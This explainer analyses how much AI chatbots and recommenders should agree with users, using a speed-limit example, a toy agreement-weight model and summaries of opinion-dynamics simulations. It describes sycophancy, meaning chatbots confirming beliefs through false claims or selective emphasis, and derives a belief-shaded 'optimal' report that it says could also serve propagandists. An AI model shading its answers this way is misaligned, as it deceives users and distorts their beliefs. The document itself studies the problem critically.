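# Truthful versus belief-confirming AI reports and their effects on echo chambers

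## What it means for an AI to inform or to agree

Many people now get information through artificial intelligence (AI), including chatbots that answer their questions and recommender systems that choose the posts and articles in their feeds. Either kind of system can report what its evidence supports or lean toward what the user already believes. Researchers in computer science, psychology, economics and philosophy study how that lean affects the accuracy of people's beliefs and the divisions between groups. The usual worry is that software that agrees with everyone will make people more certain and push them further apart. A less obvious possibility is that a little agreement keeps people listening who would otherwise stop.

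Suppose a town lowers the speed limit on its main roads from 30 to 20 miles an hour, and a year later two residents ask the same chatbot how much the change cut road injuries. Ana campaigned for the lower limit and thinks it cut injuries by 20 percent. Ben drives a delivery van and thinks it made no difference. The chatbot can find figures, invented for this example, showing that injuries fell 10 percent, from 200 in the year before the change to 180 in the year after. In nearby towns that kept the old limit, injuries fell 4 percent. The best estimate is therefore that the lower limit cut injuries by about 6 percent, though a single year's numbers can vary a lot by chance.

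If the chatbot answers truthfully, Ana and Ben both hear a figure of about 6 percent, along with the comparison and the warning about luck. If it simply agrees, Ana hears that the limit cut injuries by a fifth and Ben hears that injuries never fell, and anyone who looks up the figures can catch both falsehoods. But the chatbot could also agree with each of them without saying anything false. It could tell Ana that injuries fell by 10 percent and that the worst junction had none all year. It could tell Ben that injuries also fell in towns that kept the old limit, and that they rose on two streets in his own town. Because Ana doesn't hear about the other towns and Ben doesn't hear that his town did better than they did, both may become more confident in what they already believed.

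A *truthful report* states what the AI's evidence supports, whatever the user believes. A *belief-confirming report* is one that the AI has shifted toward the user's existing belief through false claims, selected facts or emphasis. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models forbids creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis, which it counts as deception. The constitution still allows Claude to choose what to emphasize out of kindness. If someone's pet has died of a preventable illness and they ask whether they could have done something differently, Claude need not dwell on what would have saved the animal. It can point out that things look clearer in hindsight, as long as the owner isn't left with a false picture.

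A truthful report can still be wrong. If the lower limit actually cut injuries by 8 percent, the honest answer of 6 percent is off by 2 percentage points because the chatbot had only one year of figures.

### What a report can teach

A *prior belief* is what someone believes before seeing new evidence, and *updating* is changing that belief in response. The standard rule for updating well is Bayes' rule, p(h|d) ∝ p(d|h) p(h). It means that the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing data d is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of seeing that data if h were true. Suppose Ana thinks the claim that the limit reduced injuries at all is 80 percent likely to be true, and Ben thinks it is 30 percent likely. Both then see evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so each doubles their odds. Ana's odds go from 4:1 to 8:1, or about 89 percent,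 and Ben's go from 3:7 to 6:7, or about 46 percent.

Now suppose Ana's chatbot would have told her the limit worked whatever the figures showed. Its answer is then equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the odds don't change, and Ana should stay at 80 percent if she knows this about the chatbot. *Informativeness* is how much a report can teach a user about the truth, given what the user knows about how the system made it. For example, suppose Ben believes the effect is zero and knows that his chatbot moves its estimates halfway toward his own. If it tells him "3 percent," he can work out that the evidence pointed to 6 percent. If it moved its estimates all the way, it would always tell him "zero," and he would learn nothing about the evidence.

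The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen similarly argues in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* that reading the same headline in many copies of the same newspaper gives no extra reason to believe it. He adds that a fan of the Paleo diet shouldn't take much comfort from the agreement of friends chosen because they like the diet, even if each friend reached that view independently, because the choice of friends guaranteed the agreement.

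Most users don't know how far a chatbot leans toward agreeing with them, so they can't correct for it. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) analyse a chatbot that picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis, while the user updates their beliefs as though the examples were an unbiased sample of the world. The user becomes more certain but gets no closer to the truth. This happens even if the user has no *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek, accept or give more weight to information that fits an existing belief. A user with that bias would presumably fare worse.

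### Agreement and flattery

This tendency in an AI system is called *sycophancy*. The dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) mostly describe a sycophant as someone who insincerely flatters the powerful for personal gain. AI research can use the term without implying that motive. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gives its broad meaning as agreeing with users even when agreement is unwarranted.

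What counts as unwarranted is harder to settle. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts a response as sycophantic only if the model repeats a user's false claim despite answering a neutral question correctly. This excludes ignorance, as well as genuine agreement when the user happens to be right. But it would also miss the selective answers to Ana and Ben, which contain no false claim. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) use a wider definition. They call a response sycophantic when it shifts toward a belief, preference or self-image the user has signalled, and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or completeness. This covers leaving out the neighbouring towns, but not warmth alone. The wider definition fits the problem better, though someone has to judge what a complete answer would have contained.

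Flattery in tone is separate from agreement in substance. As Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Praise*, a model may disagree with a user while praising them to excess, or agree without praising them at all. They judge praise against what the user's contribution and expected ability warrant, so a simple sum merits praise from a five-year-old but not from an engineer. Ben might be told that his question is brilliant and that the answer is 6 percent, or he might get a curt "no effect". If an experiment changes tone and substance together, its results can't show which one influenced people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* avoids this problem because its agreeing, neutral and challenging chatbots share the same instructions on tone and formatting and differ only in how they respond to the user's views.

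Agreement in substance also comes in degrees. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes four personas built from one model. One was told to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason, while a "hard-sycophantic" one supported the user's position and moved further toward it under pushback. The *agreement weight* α measures the degree of agreement as the share of a report that comes from the user's own belief, from 0 (fully truthful) to 1 (fully confirming).

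### Being wrong and being divided

*Belief error* is the distance between a person's belief and the truth. If the true effect of the speed limit is 8 percent, Ana, who believes it is 20, is off by 12 points, and Ben, who believes it is 0, is off by 8. *Polarisation* is the distance between groups' beliefs. With one person in each group, it is the 20 points between Ana and Ben.

Two people's errors must add up to at least the distance between their views, so if they are 20 points apart, at least one of them must be 10 or more points from the truth. Bad polarisation on a factual question therefore means that somebody is badly wrong. But people can also agree and be badly wrong. If Ben adopted Ana's view, the polarisation would end, but his error would rise from 8 points to 12.

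Polarisation is harder to measure across a whole population. In *Opinion dynamics*, a review of mathematical models of how opinions change, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) find that researchers agree only on which cases are most and least polarised. Polarisation is greatest when two equal camps sit at opposite ends of the scale, and least when everyone shares one opinion, however extreme. Researchers have no standard way to rank the cases in between. Hostility between groups, or *affective polarisation*, is a separate concept that concerns how people feel about the other side rather than what either side thinks about an issue such as speed limits.

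Whether the town *should* keep the lower limit is a question of value. Ana and Ben could both accept the 6 percent and still disagree, because Ana cares most about injuries and Ben about how long his deliveries take. Researchers can measure the gap between their answers on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", but they can't look up which answer is true, if any is. Philosophers dispute whether moral questions have true answers, and Nguyen suggests that morality and aesthetics may be areas where no empirical test can show whether a supposed expert really is one. So on questions of value, a study can show whether an AI moved people's views closer together or further apart, but not whether anyone's views became more correct.

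Real disputes mix facts and values, and people's values can affect what they believe about the facts. *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (2026) models people who hold factual beliefs separately from opinions and may revise those beliefs to fit their opinions. After her neighbours have shifted her opinion, a simulated person named Alice looks for the beliefs that best support the new opinion, and among those she adopts the ones closest to what she believed before. Ben might similarly decide that the limit is a nuisance and then lower his estimate of its benefits. A chatbot that endorsed only his values, and not his factual beliefs, could still end up changing those beliefs.

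### What reaches a person, and whom a person trusts

Ana and Ben have other sources besides the chatbot. Popular writing about such sources tends to use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" interchangeably, but Nguyen argues that this confuses two different problems. An *epistemic bubble* is a social structure that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. Someone whose friends are all professors of aesthetics might hear everything about new opera and miss that their country is sliding into fascism. A *filter bubble* is an epistemic bubble that technology creates through personalised search results or a ranked feed. In an *echo chamber*, members may hear outside voices clearly but have learned to distrust them, and the beliefs that hold the group together include the reasons for that distrust.

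Bubbles and echo chambers can each exist without the other. Suppose Ben's feed shows him only posts by drivers who hate the new limit. He is in a bubble, but if a neighbour shows him the injury figures, he has no particular reason to dismiss them, and they may be enough to change his mind. Now suppose instead that Ben belongs to a group that reads the council's figures every month and believes the council makes them up. He is in an echo chamber, although he isn't missing any information. Each new release even strengthens the group's belief, because its leaders predicted that the council would publish figures like these. Nguyen calls this manoeuvre "evidential preemption", a term from the philosopher Endre Begby. So data on how many people read news from both sides can be evidence against bubbles, but it doesn't settle whether echo chambers exist.

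In *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs*, Bouwknegt (2025) defines a bubble as a shortage of links between people in a network and an echo chamber as a shortage of trust along the links they have, adding that the two often overlap in practice. Many researchers ignore the distinction. Starnini and colleagues define echo chambers by what people mostly see, which is closer to Nguyen's bubble, so readers need to know what a study measured to interpret its findings about "echo chambers". From here on, the term means a group whose members both mostly hear one another's shared view and discount outsiders.

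A belief-confirming chatbot amounts to a filter bubble of one person. A truthful one can burst a bubble just by answering the question, but an echo chamber's members may dismiss it as another lying outsider. Nguyen thinks escaping an echo chamber depends on trust, and gives the example of Derek Black, whose neo-Nazi father groomed him to lead the movement. Black left it after a Jewish fellow student, Matthew Stevenson, began inviting him to Shabbat dinners. In Nguyen's telling, Stevenson earned Black's trust by being kind and generous, rather than by conceding that Black had a point.

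### Two rules for how opinions move

Researchers study many people at once with *opinion-dynamics models*, in which simulated people change their opinions as they hear from each other and from other sources. Starnini and colleagues describe the two update rules that matter most here.

In DeGroot averaging, named after Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's. The rule is x_i(t+1) = Σ_j A_ij x_j(t), where A_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j, and each person's weights add up to 1. If Ana and Ben each give three quarters of the weight to themselves and a quarter to the other, they move from 20 and 0 to 15 and 5, then to 12.5 and 7.5, and eventually converge on 10. A group reaches consensus this way if every member can influence every other, directly or through others. Nothing in the rule pulls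 the consensus toward the truth, and Ana and Ben settle on 10 because it is halfway between their starting opinions.

*Bounded confidence* adds the condition that people average only with those whose opinions lie within a fixed distance of their own. With a limit of 10 points, Ana and Ben alone would ignore each other forever. Suppose Carla joins them, believing in an effect of 10 percent, which is just close enough for both to listen to her. If everyone gives equal weight to each opinion within reach, including their own, Ana moves to 15 and Ben to 5, while Carla stays at 10. Ana and Ben are now within 10 points of each other, so all three reach 10 in the next round. With a limit of 8 points, none of them would ever change their opinion.

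The two rules have opposite implications for chatbot design. Suppose Ana gives equal weight to her own view and the chatbot's report. Under plain averaging, the truthful report of 6 moves her from 20 to 13, a report shaded halfway toward her view moves her to 16.5, and full agreement leaves her at 20, so any shading slows her movement toward the truth. Under bounded confidence with a limit of 10 points, she ignores the truthful report because it is 14 points away. The half-shaded report, at 13, is within the limit, so it moves her closer to the truth than either the truthful report or full agreement would. However, the evidence doesn't support that report. This example doesn't establish whether partial agreement would also work better than no agreement or full agreement with real people and real chatbots.

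## A simple model that moves from full truth to full agreement

Ana's half-shaded answer is one point on a scale, and a small model can cover the rest of it. Let θ be the truth, a number between 0 and 1, and let b be what a user currently believes. The AI knows both and reports

m = αb + (1 − α)θ

where α is the agreement weight, running from 0 for the plain truth to 1 for the user's own belief. As in a bounded-confidence model, the user ignores any report that is further from their belief than a fixed tolerance, ε. Otherwise they move a fraction w of the way toward it. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration.

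### How much agreement gets a hearing

Write d for the distance between the user's belief and the truth. The report is then (1 − α)d away from the user's belief, and a user who accepts it moves by w(1 − α)d. Less agreement means more movement, so the AI should agree as little as it can while still getting a hearing, which requires (1 − α)d ≤ ε. If d is no larger than ε, the user will tolerate the plain truth and the best setting is α = 0. If d is larger, the best report for a single round is right at the edge of the user's tolerance:

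α = 1 − ε/d

Suppose the truth is 0.5, one group believes 0.1 and another believes 0.9. Everyone has a tolerance of 0.2 and moves halfway toward any report they accept, so w = 0.5. Both groups are 0.4 from the truth, and the formula gives α = 1 − 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

With a truthful AI, both groups hear 0.5, which is twice as far from their beliefs as they will accept, so neither group moves. At α = 0.5, the first group hears 0.3 and the second hears 0.7. Both accept the reports and move to 0.2 and 0.8, which reduces the gap between them from 0.8 to 0.6. At α = 0.75, they hear 0.2 and 0.8. They accept these reports too, but the reports are further from the truth, so the groups move only to 0.15 and 0.85, leaving a gap of 0.7. At α = 1, each group hears its own belief repeated, so nothing changes.

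An AI that agrees slightly more than the best setting wastes some of its influence, while one that agrees slightly less loses all of it. At α = 0.49, for example, the reports are 0.204 away from what people believe, and everyone ignores them.

Real people presumably don't share one sharp cutoff. Suppose their tolerances are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum T, and the AI can't tell what any one user's tolerance is. A share 1 − x/T of users then listen to a report at distance x (up to T), and each of them moves by wx. The average movement, wx(1 − x/T), is largest when x = T/2. If T is 0.4, the best report is again 0.2 away from the user's belief, so α is still 0.5. If T is 0.8, the best report is the truth itself. Half the audience ignores it, compared with a quarter for a report halfway to the truth, but those who listen move twice as far, so the truth still produces the largest average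 movement.

The derivation does not depend on θ being true. If θ were false, the same formula would give the best amount for a propagandist to shift the message toward each listener's belief.

The trick also works only if users take the shaded number at face value. A user who knew α could undo the shading, as Ben could with his chatbot, and would find the truth as far from their own belief as before. *Informed* users might therefore reject a half-shaded report for the same reason they reject a truthful one. In the model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), however, which has no tolerance limit, users who underestimate the slant are the ones who converge less.

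### Less agreement as beliefs improve

After one round at α = 0.5, the two groups are 0.3 from the truth instead of 0.4, so the formula now gives α = 1 − 0.2/0.3 = 1/3. In the next round the groups move another 0.1, to 0.3 and 0.7. The truth is now within their tolerance, so the AI can stop mixing in agreement and report only the truth. Their distance from the truth then halves each round, and after five rounds in total the gap between the groups is 0.05. If the AI had kept α at 0.5, each round would have removed only a quarter of the remaining distance, and the gap after five rounds would be about 0.19.

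Lowering α like this is also the fastest way to the truth in this model. A user can move at most wε in one round, and starting a round closer to the truth never leaves them further from it than a more distant start would, so taking a smaller step now can't get them there sooner. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (2026) proves a similar result for a network. If recommendations target individuals and change over time, a "greedy" policy reaches the desired state in the shortest time, whatever opinions people start with. Broadcasting is less reliable, and the analysis suggests that more aggressive broadcast recommendations can be counterproductive.

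To follow this schedule, the AI has to know what each user believes and how much contradiction they will tolerate, and keep updating both estimates. But a chatbot usually has to guess a user's belief from a few sentences. A chatbot that agrees by the same amount with everyone, for as long as they talk, isn't following the schedule. The model therefore does little to justify ordinary sycophancy, even if its assumptions about people are right.

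### When truthful assistants lose users

There is a second way to get a middle optimum. Suppose users believe whatever they hear (there is no tolerance limit), but some of them won't use an assistant that contradicts them. Let p be the chance that someone uses a fully truthful assistant, and suppose that use rises in a straight line until everyone uses a fully agreeable one. The chance of use is then p + (1 − p)α. People who use the assistant move by w(1 − α)d, and people who don't stay where they are. The average movement is therefore proportional to

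(p + (1 − p)α)(1 − α)

More agreement brings in more people and teaches each of them less. The derivative with respect to α is 1 − 2p − 2(1 − p)α, and setting it to zero gives

α = (1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p))

This is positive only if p is below one half. If at least half of people would use a truthful assistant, the best policy is to tell the truth, even though the others won't use it.

With p = 0.2, the best α is 0.6/1.6, or 0.375. Half of people then use the assistant, and the average movement is about 56 percent greater than with a fully truthful assistant. Doubling the agreement weight to 0.75 raises use to 80 percent of people, but the average movement falls to the same level as at α = 0. Even if nobody would use a truthful assistant, the best α is only 0.5.

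Unlike the tolerance formula, this one doesn't contain d, so the recommended amount of agreement is the same for someone who is slightly wrong and someone who is badly wrong. That would change if badly mistaken people were more likely to leave, which seems plausible.

The result also depends on what people do after they leave. The model assumes they keep their old belief. If they would instead go to a more accurate source, the AI has no reason to move its answers toward their beliefs to keep them. It has more reason to do so than in the model if they would go to a source that pushes them further from the truth.

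*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* cites a finding that human preference data can favour responses that agree with users even when those responses are no more truthful. But many people who enjoy hearing that they are right would still come back to an assistant that corrected them. To estimate p, researchers would need to know how many people stop using a truthful assistant and what they use afterwards.

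### If nobody rejects or leaves

If we drop both assumptions, the middle optimum disappears. Everyone then accepts every report and keeps using the assistant, so a user's error after one round is d(1 − w(1 − α)), which increases with α. In the example with groups at 0.1 and 0.9, a truthful report would move them to 0.3 and 0.7, halving both their errors and the gap between them. The half-shaded report would move them only to 0.2 and 0.8.

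A lot depends on whether people really shut out reports that are too far from what they think, and modellers have made quite different assumptions about this. *Opinion dynamics model based on cognitive biases* (Sobkowicz, 2017) gives each simulated person a filter that reshapes incoming information before they update on it by Bayes' rule. When these people face an objective source, they either reach a consensus on the truth or stay divided, depending on how effective the filter is. With a weak enough filter, truthful reports would bring people to the truth without being shaded toward what they already believe.

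Sobkowicz also distinguishes confirmation bias from politically motivated reasoning, which favours information that fits the identity of the person's group. The distinction matters for the agreement weight because the formula for m moves the report toward the user's *own* belief. If Ben rejects the injury figures because other drivers would think less of him for accepting them, a number slightly closer to his own may not help.

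Other models work in the opposite way to a tolerance limit. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a sycophantic chatbot builds a feedback barrier around a user's false belief, and contrary evidence restores the true belief if it is strong enough to overcome the barrier. In that model, a diluted correction might fail where the full one would succeed.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, model a population in which well-connected "teachers" gradually learn the truth and influence everyone else. A teacher's pull on a neighbour is proportional to the distance between their beliefs, so a neighbour never ignores a teacher for being too far away, and an AI designed for that population would have no reason to approach people gently. Under a fixed budget, if the teachers start out as mistaken as everyone else, a few who move quickly toward the truth turn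 the population toward it sooner than many who move slowly.

These models can't all describe the same person at the same moment, and only experiments on people can show which model describes them best.

### What a sweep should measure

A *parameter sweep* runs a model repeatedly while changing one setting in steps. A sweep of α should record several outcomes, because the best value of α can depend on which outcome is used to judge it. Suppose one group has two people with beliefs of 0.1 and 0.3, another has two people with beliefs of 0.7 and 0.9, and the truth is 0.5.

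The *mean belief error* is 0.3, and the *gap between groups*, measured between their average beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8, is 0.6.

The *between-group share* is the fraction of the total variance in beliefs due to differences between the groups' averages. The variance of all four beliefs is 0.1. It would be 0.09 if everyone held their group's average belief, so the share is 0.09/0.1 = 0.9. With a share this high, you can predict a person's belief fairly well from their group.

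Finally, the *spread of reports* is how much the AI's reports differ between users, so it roughly measures filter bubbles. Every report contains the same θ, so reports vary only because users' beliefs do, and the variance of the reports is α² times the variance of the beliefs.

With the same tolerance of 0.2 and w = 0.5 as before, one round gives these results:

| Agreement weight α | Mean belief error | Gap between groups | Between-group share | Variance of reports |
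|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.263 | 0.525 | 0.78 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.450 | 0.90 | 0.025 |
| 0.75 | 0.263 | 0.525 | 0.90 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.90 | 0.100 |

The error and the gap are both smallest at α = 0.5, but α = 0.25 is worse than α = 0. At 0.25 the reports are still too far from the two outer people's beliefs to influence them, and the two inner people get less accurate reports than they would at 0. A researcher who tested only 0, 0.25 and 1 would conclude that agreement never helps.

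α = 0 does best on the other two measures. Truthful reports influence only the two moderates, which leaves each group more divided internally and lowers the between-group share. The spread of reports is zero because everyone receives the same report, although half of them ignore it. If the AI treated people differently, using α = 0.5 for the outer pair and telling the inner pair the truth, the mean error would fall to 0.2 and the gap to 0.4, both lower than in any row of the table.

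The conflict gets worse when the truth doesn't lie between the groups. If the truth is at 0.9 and the groups are at 0.2 and 0.8, the mean error is 0.4. Moving both groups to 0.5 ends their disagreement but leaves the mean error at 0.4, because one group gains as much accuracy as the other loses. With a tolerance of 0.2, a truthful AI moves the nearer group to 0.85, while the further group ignores the report. The gap widens from 0.6 to 0.65, but the mean error falls to 0.375. Judged on polarisation alone, the truthful AI has made things worse, which seems like the wrong verdict on a question of fact.

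Published simulations produce similar conflicts between measures. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reports a simulated social network in which a polarisation index rose by 0.858 while an index of "global disagreement" fell by 0.295. The paper describes this as polarisation with local alignment.

Many simulations have no labelled groups, so researchers look for clusters of similar opinions instead. *Bounded-Confidence Models of Multidimensional Opinions with Topic-Weighted Discordance* (2025) points out that a population split into two equal clusters can be more fragmented than one split into a large majority and a small minority, so a measure of fragmentation should include the clusters' sizes as well as their number.

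### Counting echo chambers

Kataoka, Euzenat and Hasebe, in *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers*, try to count echo chambers directly. They simulate 100 people joined by 400 links, each link meaning that one person listens to another. People listen only to neighbours whose views are within their tolerance, and they sometimes drop a neighbour outside it and follow someone new. After 5,000 steps the researchers look for groups in which everyone can reach everyone else by following links. Such a group counts as an echo chamber if it passes three tests:

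- **Segregation:** no more than half of the members' links lead outside the group.
- **Homogeneity:** the two members who are furthest apart differ by no more than 0.00001 on an opinion scale from 0 to 1. For factual beliefs, members must agree exactly.
- **Reinforcement:** the largest difference between members has never grown while the group has existed.

An error in the analysis code affected the third test and made every echo-chamber figure in the original conference paper wrong. The researchers published a corrected version in November 2026, in which five of their six hypotheses held up. The failed hypothesis was that people who keep their opinions and factual beliefs consistent with each other form more *opinion* echo chambers than people who exchange both without keeping them consistent.

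In the corrected results, people who exchange only opinions form an average of 1.71 opinion echo chambers, which contain 97.2 percent of the population. If they exchange factual beliefs as well, they form 2.59 chambers containing 85.7 percent. If they also keep their opinions and factual beliefs consistent with each other, they form 1.97 chambers containing 19.3 percent. The number of chambers alone would be misleading, because it is higher in the third case than in the first even though far fewer people are in one.

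For belief echo chambers, however, keeping opinions and beliefs consistent raises the average number from 2.41 to 2.85 and barely changes their share of the population. When the researchers varied tolerance, more tolerant people formed fewer echo chambers of both kinds.

None of the three tests refers to the truth. If all 100 people listened to one another and settled on the correct answer, without their differences ever growing, they would count as one echo chamber with no polarisation and no error. One person alone can't count as an echo chamber, because all of that person's links lead outside. This is a problem for studying chatbots, because at α = 1 an AI gives each user only their own belief. That is a complete filter bubble, but this method would find no echo chambers in it. Kataoka and colleagues built their tests for people who influence each other, so a study of AI advisers would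 also need to measure belief error and the spread of reports.

### Simulations that vary how far an AI agrees

The middle settings derived above follow from assuming that people reject distant reports or abandon truthful assistants, and aren't findings. No published simulation appears to move an AI adviser from truth to agreement in steps across a whole population and measure both accuracy and division. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a single user talking to a chatbot.

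*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) comes closest. It used language models to play both the people and the AI adviser in 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, such as that parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Each simulated person first rated a statement on a five-point scale and gave a brief reason. In each of seven rounds, they then heard from another simulated person and from the AI, and rated the statement again. They remembered only their last four interactions.

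The researchers instructed the AI to agree, disagree or stay neutral. They gave it either no information about the person, the person's latest response, or a profile with details such as religion. Some discussion groups had four very similar people, and others had seven more varied people.

The main index is the absolute difference between the average final ratings with and without the AI. In the varied groups, a neutral AI with no information about the person shifted the average by 0.069 points. A disagreeing AI shifted it by 0.123 with no information, by 0.098 when given the person's response, and by 0.211 when given the profile. The largest shift is only about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale.

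Disagreement generally moved ratings more than agreement did. Grisold and Schneider suggest that this is partly because someone who already strongly agrees can't move further in that direction. Their simulated people don't seem to have ignored an AI for contradicting them, although a strict tolerance limit would require them to. But language models simulating people may be easier to persuade than real people, so this is weak evidence against such a limit.

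The neutral AI shifted the average more in the groups of similar people, by 0.123 points instead of 0.069. The researchers attribute this to similar people pushing one another toward extreme views and a neutral voice moderating those views. They add that this doesn't mean language models necessarily reduce polarisation.

Their index couldn't establish that in any case, because it compares averages. If two groups moved from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.2 and 0.8, their combined average wouldn't change, so the index would be zero. The study also can't measure accuracy, since its statements are mostly about what people ought to do, and a neutral answer to such a question isn't the same as a truthful one. Because it uses a single "agree" instruction, it can't test levels of agreement between neutral and full.

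Disasters would be a better setting for a proper sweep from full truth to full agreement, because the truth soon comes out. *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information* (2026) studies how warnings and reassurance compete in an evacuation game played over several rounds. The researchers fitted their model to one round of one scenario, in which a disaster struck every time, and checked it against the others. They then simulated what happens when outside agents join a random network. But the four scenarios differ in when the disaster strikes, not in how far an adviser agrees with the people deciding whether to leave.

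## Simulated networks with recommenders and AI advisers

The people in the model above hear only from an AI. Ana and Ben also talk to neighbours, who have their own chatbots and feeds, so what an AI tells one person can reach people who never asked it anything. The neighbours have other information, so they might correct a misleading AI's mistakes, but they might also pass them on.

### When a feed brings similar people together

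A recommender system can favour agreement without writing a word, just by choosing whom people hear from. To study this, Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, changed one rule in a bounded-confidence model. The simulation picks a person i at random and then picks a partner j with probability

p_i(j) = d_ij^(−γ) / Σ_k d_ik^(−γ)

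where d_ij is the distance between their opinions and γ is the strength of the bias. At γ = 0, everyone is equally likely to be the partner. At γ = 1, someone 0.1 away is twice as likely as someone 0.2 away, and at γ = 2 they are four times as likely. If the pair are within the tolerance ε of each other, both move to the midpoint.

The researchers started 500 people at random opinions between 0 and 1 and ran each setting 100 times. With a tolerance of 0.35, the unbiased model ends in consensus, but a second cluster begins to appear when the bias, γ, reaches about 1.3. With a tolerance of 0.32, the average number of clusters is close to two by γ = 1.6. With a tolerance of 0.2, the population splits in two even without bias, and raising γ moves the number of clusters toward three. With a tolerance above 0.4, the population always ends in one cluster.

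But settling can take a long time. With a tolerance of 0.4, the time to settle grows roughly as exp(γ^3.4), so it is about 2.7 times as long at γ = 1 as with no bias, and about 53 times as long at γ = 1.5. Each meeting reduces the total disagreement in proportion to the distance between the two people, and the bias makes people mostly meet others they already nearly agree with. This slowdown happens even if nobody ignores anybody.

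So the number of clusters has a threshold that depends on tolerance, while the delay grows steadily. Even a small bias doesn't seem to reduce the delay by avoiding wasted meetings between people outside each other's tolerance, because the time grows almost as fast if you count only the meetings that change someone's opinion.

Sîrbu and colleagues assumed all of this behaviour rather than fitting it to data. They note that the result might differ if people moved away from opinions they dislike, because keeping opponents apart could then help consensus. Experiments on real feeds are a better way to test this. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) reports that, in a different model, balancing personalisation with diverse content counteracts clustering. A moderate level of personalisation may therefore be useful in some recommenders, even if it isn't in the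 one Sîrbu and colleagues modelled.

### What broadcasting the truth can fix

In 2018, researchers built a model to test whether echo chambers would form even among simulated people who use Bayes' rule, remember everything and always say what they believe. Up to 1,000 of them estimate a quantity whose true value is 0.5. Each starts with the average of five noisy samples and a level of uncertainty, σ, then exchanges estimates with people whose estimates are within some multiple of σ of their own.

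Hearing similar estimates makes people more certain, which lowers σ and narrows the range of views they accept. Many reach the truth, but others find enough people who agree with them to become sure of something false. Larger networks make this worse, because someone with an extreme view can find more people who share it.

These people may not be free of error. The researchers defend the cutoff as efficient, since nobody can keep re-examining every question. But someone who hears only from people nearby, and updates as though they were a fair sample, is doing something very like confirmation bias. The model does show that echo chambers can form without dishonesty, bad memory or differences in ability.

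The researchers tried two remedies. First they made 20 percent of people contrarians, who shared information only with those whose views were far from their own. This reduced the similarity between connected people by only about 2 percent, and had no effect when people had the narrowest listening range. Then they broadcast the true value to everyone every 20, 10 or 5 steps. The broadcasts reduced the number of people with extreme beliefs, and more frequent broadcasts worked better, but some people stayed wrong. Each broadcast had less effect than the one before, because people had become more certain of their beliefs. If real people are similar, a truthful AI will help most before they have made up their minds.

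Everyone in that model takes the broadcast into account, but people can ignore it in *Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments* (Pansanella, Sîrbu and colleagues, 2023). The study extends the model with biased meetings by adding a media outlet that always promotes an opinion of 0.5. People have the same tolerance limit for the outlet as for each other, so they ignore it if their opinions are too far from 0.5. With γ = 0, more frequent messages produced *more* clusters. People within reach of the outlet moved quickly to 0.5, which left nobody in between to draw in those at the extremes, as Carla drew in Ana and Ben.

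With a biased recommender, occasional messages reduced the number of clusters, but frequent messages increased it again. The useful middle range is in how often the outlet sends messages, not in how far it agrees with its audience. The number of clusters is also a poor guide to accuracy here. If the true value were 0.5, more frequent messages would leave more people with the correct opinion, even as the rest scattered into small extreme groups. Apart from a case study on a real network, the settings are again assumptions.

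*On personal recommendations in social networks* models a message's influence as fading along a bell curve instead of stopping at a cutoff. Broadcasting is also unreliable in this model, because the same broadcast can lead to either of two stable outcomes.

### When a few people filter the evidence

In *When facts fail*, Sikder, Smith and colleagues (2020) simulate people trying to work out whether a statement is true, for example that global warming is happening. Each person starts with one piece of evidence, which points the right way with probability p, a little over one half. In every round, they share all the evidence they have collected with their k neighbours. Most people accept whatever they receive. But a fraction f are biased, and when evidence contradicts their current view, they reject it with probability q and replace it with evidence that supports their view, which they then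 pass on. This replacement of evidence can represent a person's own choices or the effect of a personalised news feed.

If nobody is biased, everyone ends up with the average of the original evidence. If a few people are biased, the original evidence eventually loses its influence, and the long-run mix depends entirely on which sides the biased people settle on. Suppose there are 1,000 people and each person's piece of evidence favours the truth with probability p = 0.53. The evidence as a whole then favours the truth about 97 percent of the time. If 50 strongly biased people determine the mix, it favours the truth only about 66 percent of the time, because it depends on 50 pieces of evidence instead of 1,000. With 400 biased people, the figure rises to about 89 percent.

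But a larger biased group also divides everyone else. If x is the average share of evidence that points to the truth, the variance of that share among unbiased people is approximately

σ² ≈ (f q² / k) x(1 − x)

With x = 0.53, q = 1 and eight neighbours per person, the formula gives about 22 percent of unbiased people on the wrong side when 5 percent of the population is biased, and about 39 percent when 40 percent is biased. More neighbours reduce these shares because they provide routes around the biased people. Doubling both f and k leaves the variance unchanged, so greater connectivity can offset greater bias.

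Accuracy therefore peaks at an intermediate number of biased people. This benefit comes from opposing camps cancelling each other out, so it doesn't support a half-agreeing AI. The agreement weight corresponds more closely to q, the chance that a person or their feed swaps out unwelcome evidence, and low values of q can be the most dangerous. When q is below one half, a majority among the biased people can convert the minority, whereas above one half neither side can disappear. At q = 0.1, if more than about 56 percent of the biased people start on one side, that side's evidence eventually replaces all the rest.

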